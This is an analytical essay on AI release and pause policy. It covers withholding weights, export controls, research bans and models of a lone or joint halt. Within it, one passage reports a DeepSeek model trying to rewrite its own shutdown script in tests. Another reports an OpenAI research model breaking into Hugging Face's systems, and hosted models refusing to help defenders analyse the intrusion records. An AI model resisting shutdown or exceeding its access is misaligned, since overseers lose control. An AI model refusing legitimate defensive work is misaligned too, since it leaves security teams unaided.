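When developers withhold a new method or model, they slow a rebuilder more if the rebuilder would take a long time to get the same thing another way.

### Who would find out anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people who want to prevent misuse. Much of their answer depends on whether attackers would have the knowledge even if nobody published it, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers.

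Researchers often justify publishing a result by saying that a rival group may be about to publish it too. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this, because if every group reasons this way, the result comes out even when all of them would rather it didn't. They think a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do. Normally nobody can decide that for the whole field, but a halt agreement could set a rule for everyone.

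Publishing also makes no difference to people who can't use what they read. It matters most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. A new idea helps strong teams that were already close to finding it. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford the training run.

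After a halt, withholding papers would mostly hold back states that have data centres and engineers but few original researchers, while withholding weights would mostly hold back small groups. Either measure would hinder the United States and China least, because their own researchers could probably rediscover much of what others kept secret.

Publication can help defenders too, but how much varies by field. When someone reports a flaw in a program, the maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. But knowing how to enrich uranium does little to protect a city from a bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe place AI between these cases and tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications do more harm than good to security. They don't count the benefits to science and the economy. Rebuilding after a halt looks more like the uranium case, because knowing a better training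 method does little to help one state stop another from using it, although inspectors would need to know what to look for.

### GPT-2 and the bird flu papers

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, starting with 124 million weights and ending with 1.5 billion. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw warn the software's maker before telling the public.

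The two Brown University graduates who rebuilt the largest version published theirs about two and a half months before OpenAI did. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the pair wanted to show that withholding it was futile, because a malicious person could do the same. They showed that two capable people could rebuild it, but OpenAI had already published its method and the smaller models, so they only had to repeat the work at a larger size. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also announced that summer that he had rebuilt the model, then decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. His version turned out to be weaker than the original, but OpenAI's example had still persuaded someone who might have undone its policy.

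OpenAI used the delay to study misuse with outside researchers, and by November it had found no strong evidence of any, so the delay may have prevented very little. A more dangerous model would have been a better test of withholding.

Biologists had faced a similar decision a few years earlier. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 seldom passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

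In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked both journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals held the papers back while officials looked, without success, for a workable way to give those details to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. Nobody had a procedure for deciding who qualified, and the details would probably not have stayed secret once hundreds of people had them.

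A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the advisory board read revised versions and also came to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his final manuscript abroad, which he did under protest, and the licence was granted.

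The papers came out because officials decided they should, so the case doesn't show that the details couldn't have been kept secret. But two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, and a third might have followed. AI developers have one advantage over the virologists, which is that they can host a model and let people use it without learning how to make it.

### How much time withholding buys

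Commey offers a mathematical model of a developer's decision to release or withhold a finished AI system that people could use for attack or defence. If the developer withholds it, other groups look for a substitute. They might build one, steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or download a foreign release.

The mathematical model assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The probability that the group still has nothing after t years is then e^(−λt). Releasing the AI model gives it to everybody at once, but adds nothing for a group that would have had a substitute by then. If the AI model is worth q to a group, release therefore adds, on average, this much to what the group can do at time t:

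q × e^(−λt)

Commey uses a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders, many of whom have less money and fewer ways around a restriction. At these rates, adversaries wait just over a year on average and defenders about 17 months.

| Time since the developer withheld the model | Adversaries without a substitute | Defenders without a substitute |
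|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |
| 5 years | 0.9% | 3% |

If the AI model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds more to what defenders can do after a year than to what adversaries can do, so withholding it would mostly hold back the defenders it was meant to protect. But this result depends entirely on how quickly each group finds a substitute, and Commey chose those rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, 82% of adversaries and only 22% of defenders would still have no substitute after a year. Casual attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute on their own, gain almost the full q from a release.

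A group's rate is the sum of the rates for all the ways it could get a substitute, and a halt could remove several of those ways. If governments shut down hosted models and stopped new releases, a rebuilder could no longer distil, rent or download a substitute. Suppose those routes made up half of the adversaries' rate of 0.95. Then 62% of adversaries would still have no substitute after a year, and 9% after five. A company that withholds a model while its rivals keep publishing therefore gains much less time than it would if they all stopped.

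The constant rate is unrealistic for some rebuilders. A group whose training run would take 16 years on its 16 chips has almost no chance of finishing in the first year. Commey also assumes that no single event changes everybody's chances at once. A halt would do that, so rates measured during a race would be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

### Which release policy is best

Commey compares four policies by adding up each one's benefits, subtracting its harms, and giving less weight to later effects. The calculation covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions and another 2,048 drawn from wider ranges.

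| Policy | What favours it | Best in | Best in, with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted or restricted access | Severe casual misuse and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | High casual misuse, but large benefits from eventual release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Moderate casual misuse | 43.6% | 33.4% |
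| Open weights with few restrictions | Very little casual misuse | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Skilled adversaries can remove safeguards from downloaded weights, but many casual users won't bother. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work, so they aren't worth having when there is little misuse to prevent. A head start helps defenders only if they put their protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. Under Commey's main assumptions, the best head start lasts 1.72 years and gives a defender a 72% chance of being ready in time. If defenders are slow and adversaries are quick, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

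Commey's model subtracts a single penalty for irreversibility from the value of a release, representing lasting harm that people could have limited if they had been able to recall the copies. Commey sets the penalty at 0.38 for weights with safeguards, 0.52 for weights with few restrictions, and zero for restricted access. Postponing a release by 1.72 years reduces the penalty for weights with safeguards from 0.38 to 0.21, because the model discounts later harm. This reduction of 0.17 is larger than the head start's whole advantage over immediate release, which is only 0.045. If the penalty is high enough, restricted access beats immediate release however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

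A halt might last for decades, but at Commey's discount rate a harm ten years away counts for only 3% as much as the same harm today. Nearly all the long-term damage from a release would therefore have to be included in the one-time cost, which the analyst chooses. An analyst who thinks each new release makes a future halt much harder to enforce would set that cost high.

### What governments and companies restrict now

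The US export rule of January 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of published weights "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The rule also exempted any private model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so each stronger open release would have reduced the number of models it covered.

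This was reasonable if the aim was to protect only what adversaries couldn't already download. But it gave developers abroad a reason to publish. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the weights of any advanced model they trained on American-controlled chips fell under US export controls unless the developers made those weights public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it. The government next restricted AI models in June 2026, when it acted against two hosted ones. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the following day, according to Lawfare.

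China's government has supported open-weight models, partly to make up for its shortage of chips. But in July 2026, Reuters reported that the government was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes this to growing concern about the models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and CNAS (2026) says the options included barring public release.

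By August, the outline of China's policy on open-weight models was visible. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected the government to let companies release basic models freely, to review frontier models for security risks, and to keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. Beijing has also announced draft export controls, which CNAS describes as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025 and Chinese companies have kept releasing models. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

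On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek announced its own limits on releasing weights. It still intends to publish them, but a model that it approves for its hosted service will now need separate approval before anyone can download it. DeepSeek will test such models with its server safeguards switched off, because people who download the weights won't have those safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and 12% with them.

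*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes three levels of review in DeepSeek's new risk management policy. DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the best existing open-weight model once it passes the usual safety tests. If the model is at least that strong, it also needs further risk analysis and an ethics committee's approval. If it matches the best hosted models, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient margin of safety.

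DeepSeek grades each kind of risk separately. One kind is loss of control, which, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, includes a model's ability to create or improve AI systems by itself. That ability would be especially valuable to anyone trying to rebuild advanced AI after a halt.

DeepSeek is in effect asking whether people can already download an equally good model. This is sensible for a single release, but the standard loosens whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. If several companies followed the same policy, each release could raise the limit for the others. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against this kind of reasoning. DeepSeek also judges its own compliance.

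### Banning the research itself

Withholding weights doesn't stop companies from improving their methods, so the MIRI draft would also ban some of the research. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Steady progress would force inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters, and a sudden breakthrough would be worse because governments might get no warning. Someone might also find a different way to build AI that needs few chips, and inspectors who watch data centres would miss it.

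The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Researchers could still work on narrower uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. An international office would decide which restricted work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

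Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted work, track their jobs, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies. Anyone who accidentally made a forbidden discovery would report it through a secure channel. Developers could use only approved methods in training runs large enough to require approval. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method, that would be evidence of secret research.

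Whether this is feasible depends on how many people governments have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions know the basics. The draft relies partly on most researchers wanting to obey the law and keep their jobs, which seems reasonable. A ban on funding and publication would probably stop most of the work even if inspectors caught few violators.

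Small experiments would be the hardest to detect. Karpathy's GPT-2 runs took less than 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of what the draft would let a developer use without telling anyone. Someone with a few unmonitored chips could test new ideas at that scale for years. They would miss the improvements that appear only in large runs, but a rebuilder in hiding couldn't use those. The ban would therefore be weakest against the discoveries that matter most to such a rebuilder. Important ideas can also spread in conversation, as RAND's workshop participants observed about the transformer.

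AI models could do some of the forbidden research too. Scher and colleagues say that checking what people use a running model for is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so interviews with human researchers would now miss more of this research.

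The draft's precedents cover only part of the problem. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, but those applicants have come to the government themselves. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous genetic experiments. They were worried about their own work, but many AI researchers don't think theirs is dangerous enough to stop.

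### The case for continuing to publish

The benefits of openness would matter at least as much during a halt. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that the more a developer releases, including data and code, the more outsiders can contribute to safety and oversight. The MIRI draft would lift its restrictions only after researchers had learned to make advanced AI safe, and outside researchers can study a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights. They could keep using existing open-weight models, but they couldn't examine newer ones in the same way or check a company's claim that a method is too dangerous to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe, who favour more caution about publishing, also worry that secrecy would make AI companies less accountable.

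Defenders sometimes need a model they control. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's internal research models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's security team tried to use hosted models to analyse records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the records private. Commey cautions that this was one incident, not a controlled comparison, and suggests that a defender could also keep a vetted private copy of an unpublished model.

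Poorer countries would lose more if new weights were withheld. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those countries have regions with GPUs. In his paper, also called *The Open Weight Paradox*, he argues that other countries can't train large models but can download small ones and adapt them to their own needs and languages. Without new open-weight models, these countries would have to rely more on foreign companies and send those companies their data.

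Open weights don't make these countries fully independent. Lawfare compares China's free models to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold to Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. A country that has built its services on Chinese models could also lose access to the next ones if Beijing adopts its draft controls. In a halt that covered everyone, these countries would not fall further behind, but they would be limited to the models they could download on the day it began. They might reasonably object that richer countries had stopped just after getting what they wanted.

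Gomes also argues that restrictions push people toward places where nobody supervises them. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules about chips and hosted services. They are weaker evidence about unpublished weights, because users would have no unsupervised copy to switch to unless someone stole the weights or published a comparable model.

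If only one country stops releasing open-weight models, a foreign developer may well publish one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules against open weights would let other countries take the lead in them. Even OpenAI, which doesn't release the weights of its best models, signed the technology companies' joint letter against a ban, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. These arguments are much weaker against a restriction that the United States and China enforce together, since nearly all the likely publishers are in those two countries.

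Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He would still rather leave weights open and build controls into chips to keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs. Inspectors enforcing a halt would want such a record too. But most chips now in use lack these controls and will keep working for years, so governments that wanted to act soon would still have to decide what to do about new weights.

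## What happens to a leading state that stops alone

The claim that leading states gain nothing by holding back looks most convincing when one of them stops and its rivals carry on. In practice that would mean the United States stopping while China continues.

### The case against a lone pause

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks AI companies to slow down enough to make their models safe, but says this doesn't mean halting training.

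*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei thinks those projects would take safety risks that American companies avoid, and that China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a second essay, in which Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

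Published research strengthens this objection. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would already have every public paper, program and open-weight model, and they could keep learning from them for free. On this view, a lone pause gives Chinese companies time to catch up while American companies make no progress.

### How far behind China is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Epoch AI measured this lag with the same index it used for open-weight models and nearly the same method.

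The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data end in December 2025, when the best Chinese models scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The average lag is longer for Chinese models than for open-weight models, probably in part because the open-weight group includes Meta's Llama models, which are American.

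Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain six months, which is close to how far Chinese companies lag behind American ones. Their estimate therefore seems to assume that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed after the Americans stopped. Chinese companies might slow down, because some of their progress comes from the Americans.

### Why a follower slows down

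The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes ways to slow American AI in *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group says much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered, so Chinese companies would soon have less to copy if American companies stopped improving.

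Gan turns this into an equation for the follower's progress each month:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower picks up from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, so its contribution shrinks as the follower catches up.

Take a follower that is six months behind and has been keeping pace, and count capability in months of progress at that pace. Its own research supplies 0.2 of a month's progress each month and diffusion supplies the other 0.8. Since the gap is 6, δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.133. If the leader now stops, this happens:

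| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

At its old speed the follower would have caught up in six months. It takes twelve, because by the end it is relying almost entirely on its own research. The general formula for the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 4, so the catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

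A follower with no research of its own would narrow the gap with the halted leader but never fully close it. In Gan's main scenario, the diffusion rate δ is about 0.106 per month, so diffusion alone would halve the gap every six and a half months, leaving 28% of it after one year and 8% after two.

The main scenario begins at a future date when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers. Research then speeds up as models improve and computing power doubles every six months. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

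If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even without diffusion. That is less than the six-month lag because the follower would have more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

### Where the twelve months come from

Gan calculated the 81% by taking two estimates from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and working out how much diffusion would make both true. In the simpler version of the model, a four-month lag would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. The model can't confirm that China would need a year to catch up, because that year is one of its inputs.

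For the follower to catch up in 12 months, its own research would have to run at only 13% of the leader's pace. Gan calculates that 1.7% of the leader's compute would be enough for that pace.

China has much more compute than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole, and at about 3.5 to 1 for a leading American company over a Chinese one. In Gan's model the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a ninth of the compute gives a third of the pace. Solving the equation again with these ratios, and keeping the six-month lag, gives shorter catch-up times:

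| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Diffusion's share of progress at first | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 to 1 (Gan's main scenario) | 13% | 81% | 12 months |
| 9 to 1 (whole countries) | 33% | 53% | 8.4 months |
| 3.5 to 1 (leading companies) | 53% | 24% | 6.8 months |
| Equal | 100% | None | 4.4 months |

The two middle rows are probably closer to the truth than the first. Chinese companies do much original research, as DeepSeek did with GRPO. But Chinese chips come with poor software, so a ninth of the compute may produce less than a third of the research. No leading country has ever stopped, so nobody has data to settle this. Seven to nine months seems a reasonable guess, a little longer than Scher and colleagues expect and shorter than the AI Futures Project expects.

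The amount of diffusion also affects what the leader should do to extend its pause. In the main scenario, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving diffusion, which Gan treats as a stand-in for better security around algorithms, extends that to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, a stand-in for restrictions on hardware, extends it to 13.5.

Secrecy helps less if the follower already does about half of the work itself. In the simpler version of the model, a 10% cut in the follower's own research lengthens any six-month lag by about 0.6 months. A 10% cut in diffusion adds as much only if the catch-up time is 12 months. If the catch-up time is 8.4 months, it adds about a quarter of a month.

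### Old papers and new ones

Gan's equation assumes that the follower has less to learn as it gets closer to the leader. This is reasonable for distillation, because a model can't learn much from one that is barely better. It is less convincing for papers. A company may have read about a promising method months ago and not yet had the chips or staff to try it. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua, for example, found large improvements to DeepSeek's published method two months after R1 came out.

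This kind of backlog would keep the follower moving after the leader had stopped. In the six-month example above, if half of the diffusion came from a backlog that the follower worked through at a steady rate, the follower would catch up in 7.7 months instead of 12. If all of it did, the follower would catch up in six months, and the objection to a lone pause would be right about the timing. Old papers could also help the follower after it had overtaken the leader, whereas in Gan's model diffusion ends at that point. Nobody knows how large the backlog is, but it can only shorten the pause.

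New papers would have the same effect, and a pause on training better models doesn't necessarily stop them from being published. One option in the AI Futures Project's plan would require American companies to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. Publishing is meant to remove the incentive to pass off other research as safety research, since competitors, including Chinese companies, would get the results too. The plan allows exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would be unwise for the United States alone to publish all its AI research.

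Gan acknowledges that publication affects diffusion but leaves it out of the model. If a leader kept publishing useful methods after it stopped, its follower could continue at near full speed and would then catch up in about six months. The leader could at least use the same methods when it started again.

Theft is a bigger danger. If a follower steals the leader's best weights, the gap disappears immediately, regardless of the rate of diffusion in the equation. But the risk of theft is also a reason not to race. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China might get superhuman AI right after they built it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" in that case. A company that paused and used the time to protect its models might end up with a larger lead than one that had kept going.

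### Losing the lead and getting it back

After a follower catches up, the leader can start again, and it may have far more computing power than when it stopped. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for three years and the follower overtakes it after one. But the follower's own research is very slow, and the leader's compute grows 64-fold by the end of the pause. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, less than four months after restarting.

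This result depends heavily on the follower being that slow. If the follower's research runs at a third of the leader's pace, in line with a compute ratio of 9 to 1, the follower reaches the same milestone in month 34, while the leader is still waiting. The leader would have to restart by about month 29 to reach it first. With a ratio of 3.5 to 1, the leader would have to restart by about month 19, and with equal compute, before the follower caught up.

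A leading state that paused alone would therefore lose its place at the frontier after perhaps seven to nine months, but it could still recover that place if it restarted within 18 to 30 months. These estimates assume that AI is already speeding up research, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen today.

The second deadline depends on the leader keeping its advantage in chips. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. A pause on training would leave the data centres running, and companies could still sell their existing models. Parrack estimates that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if the two countries' models were equally good.

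But companies buy chips partly because they expect to train better models with them, and a long pause might make investors less willing to pay for them. China could also use all its chips for a single project while American companies kept theirs separate, which would reduce the American advantage. However, Gan's model leaves out the fact that most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which would help the United States because it could learn from them if it fell behind.

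It also matters what the follower could do with its lead. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead seldom say what China would lead in. One country might dominate another if it could attack computer systems that the other can't defend, but not if it only had a slightly better benchmark score.

Drones need factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as software, so having the better model for a few months would probably change little on a battlefield. Hacking needs much less, and a state could use a new hacking model as soon as it had one. A state about to lose its lead would therefore have most to fear from hacking.

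### Slowing down without stopping

The leader could avoid being overtaken by slowing down instead of stopping. In Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, because the follower gains nothing from diffusion once the two are level. In the main scenario, a leader that normally spends half of its compute on making AI more capable could cut that share to 0.86% and stay ahead. The minimum share would be 5.6% if the leader had 9 times the follower's compute, and about 14% if it had 3.5 times as much.

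Those shares are still far below half, so a leader with many more chips could slow down considerably. Its lead would shrink in the meantime, and near the minimum it would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

The timing of the leader's slowdown may matter as much as its size. The AI Futures Project would do most of the slowing in the later stages, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Gan finds that this can increase the risk if the follower keeps racing. A limit on monthly risk, which slows the leader mainly in those late stages, raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower nearly catches up while both countries' AI is at its most dangerous. Devoting 5% of compute to research and 25% to safety throughout lowers the chance to 41%.

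The probabilities themselves mean little because the scenario assumes a 75% chance that full-speed development by the leader alone would end in catastrophe. The comparison is still a good reason to ask what the follower will be doing when the leader slows down.

### Whether the time is worth having

Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" for safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but if the United States halted alone, China would probably catch up in less than a year. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader for safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. This assumes that whichever country finishes first also removes the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by stopping its project. If the follower finishes its own AI and nobody can stop it, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%, because the research makes the leader's AI safer but not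 the follower's.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He still wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

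The United States would lose fairly little early in such a pause, because it would still be ahead and could restart at any time. It would lose more once Chinese models drew level, and American negotiators might then find it hard to persuade their own government to keep waiting.

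## What happens to an agreement between the leading states

If the United States and China both stopped, neither would lose its lead to the other. But a country outside the agreement could still overtake them, and either of them could cheat. Published research would make both easier, so an agreement has to give the others enough time to respond.

### Countries that don't join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the two countries halted, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years, but they add that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence.

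The outsider might need a little longer. Under Gan's formula for a follower whose leader has stopped, a country two years behind would need 29 months to catch up if a third of its progress came from the leaders, and 40 months if two-thirds did. A backlog of published methods it had not yet tried would shorten both times. In either case, the halt would be far shorter than the decades the MIRI draft allows for.

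The two governments can't take back what an outsider has already read and downloaded, but they can limit the chips it needs for its own research. In Gan's model, a follower without its own research never quite catches up. This is a strong reason to build a halt around chips rather than knowledge. Limiting chips is also practical because the chip supply chain is concentrated enough to track.

The coalition in the MIRI draft would stop selling AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out. It would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction non-members. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project by other means.

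Governments would also have to find the chips that people already own. New chips will soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1% could still matter, because 1% of Colossus 2 alone would be 11,000 H100s, which could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run in under nine days.

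The MIRI draft aims to include every country because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Few countries could train a frontier model themselves, but many could host a data centre for someone else.

### Why cheating gets easier

A state that breaks the agreement already has data centres and engineers that most outsiders lack. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind when both countries pause, and would need 12 months to catch up through a secret project. If the leader discovers the project and restarts within that time, it keeps its lead.

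The longer both countries obey the pause, the less time inspectors would have to discover a secret project that begins later. The countries' AI doesn't advance, but they keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that begins a year into the pause must make the same progress with four times the computing power, so it needs only 8.6 months. One that begins after two years needs 5.74 months. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret project could catch one in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

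They would have to work faster as the pause went on, which costs more. To work out when the cost becomes too high, Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival fails to respond in time. If the rival responds in time, both race and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once it has a 32% chance of being discovered in time for the rival to respond, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

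Suppose inspectors have w months to find a secret project and discover such projects at a constant rate of m a month. Their chance of finding one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance must be at least about 32%, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that.

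| Months into the pause | Time a cheater needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of deterring cheating reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when a cheater needs only 6.89 months. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would cost them more than the agreement was worth.

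### What the date depends on

Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until at least month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign. The result also depends on how quickly a leader can restart. A leader that needs two months to restart after discovering a breach could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

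The example also assumes a very weak follower. If the leader had nine times the follower's compute, as the United States roughly does, the follower would need 8.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Gan's results for similar cases suggest that the agreement would last between two and a half and eight months. With a ratio of 3.5 to 1, the follower would need 6.8 months, just under the minimum, and the agreement could not begin. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the minimum to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible in both cases.

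New methods would help a cheater much as new chips would. Gan leaves them out. If public research made methods three times as efficient every year while the number of chips also grew, a secret project's effective compute would grow twelvefold a year instead of fourfold. Gan finds that sixteenfold growth would bring the deadline forward to month 10.9, so twelvefold growth would presumably put it at about a year. Research that was public before the halt does not add to this growth, because a cheater has it from the first day.

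Limiting the number of chips would do more. If computing power stayed constant, a cheater would need as long to rebuild advanced AI in the fifth year as in the first, and the deadline would disappear. The MIRI draft would track new chips but let factories keep making them.

The agreement would also be more valuable to both countries if the follower promised to match the leader's safety research and inspectors could check that it did. Cooperation would then carry less risk, and both would be willing to pay for monitoring until month 25.5.

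All these dates assume that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it. If all that matters is who first builds AI that surpasses human experts, the weak follower in the main scenario gains nothing by cheating, because the leader still builds it first.

### Whether the ability to rebuild keeps the peace

A cheater in this model has to fear that the other side will restart. Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned for disarmament, made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984), which *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) discusses at length. Schell thought that states could safely give up their bombs because they could not forget how to make them. Any state that rearmed would soon face others that had done the same. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation,"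 he wrote. The treaty he proposed would have let states stay ready to manufacture weapons, within agreed limits.

The American government had considered something similar in 1946. Its Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would run the world's nuclear plants and spread them among the main powers, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize the plants on theirs.

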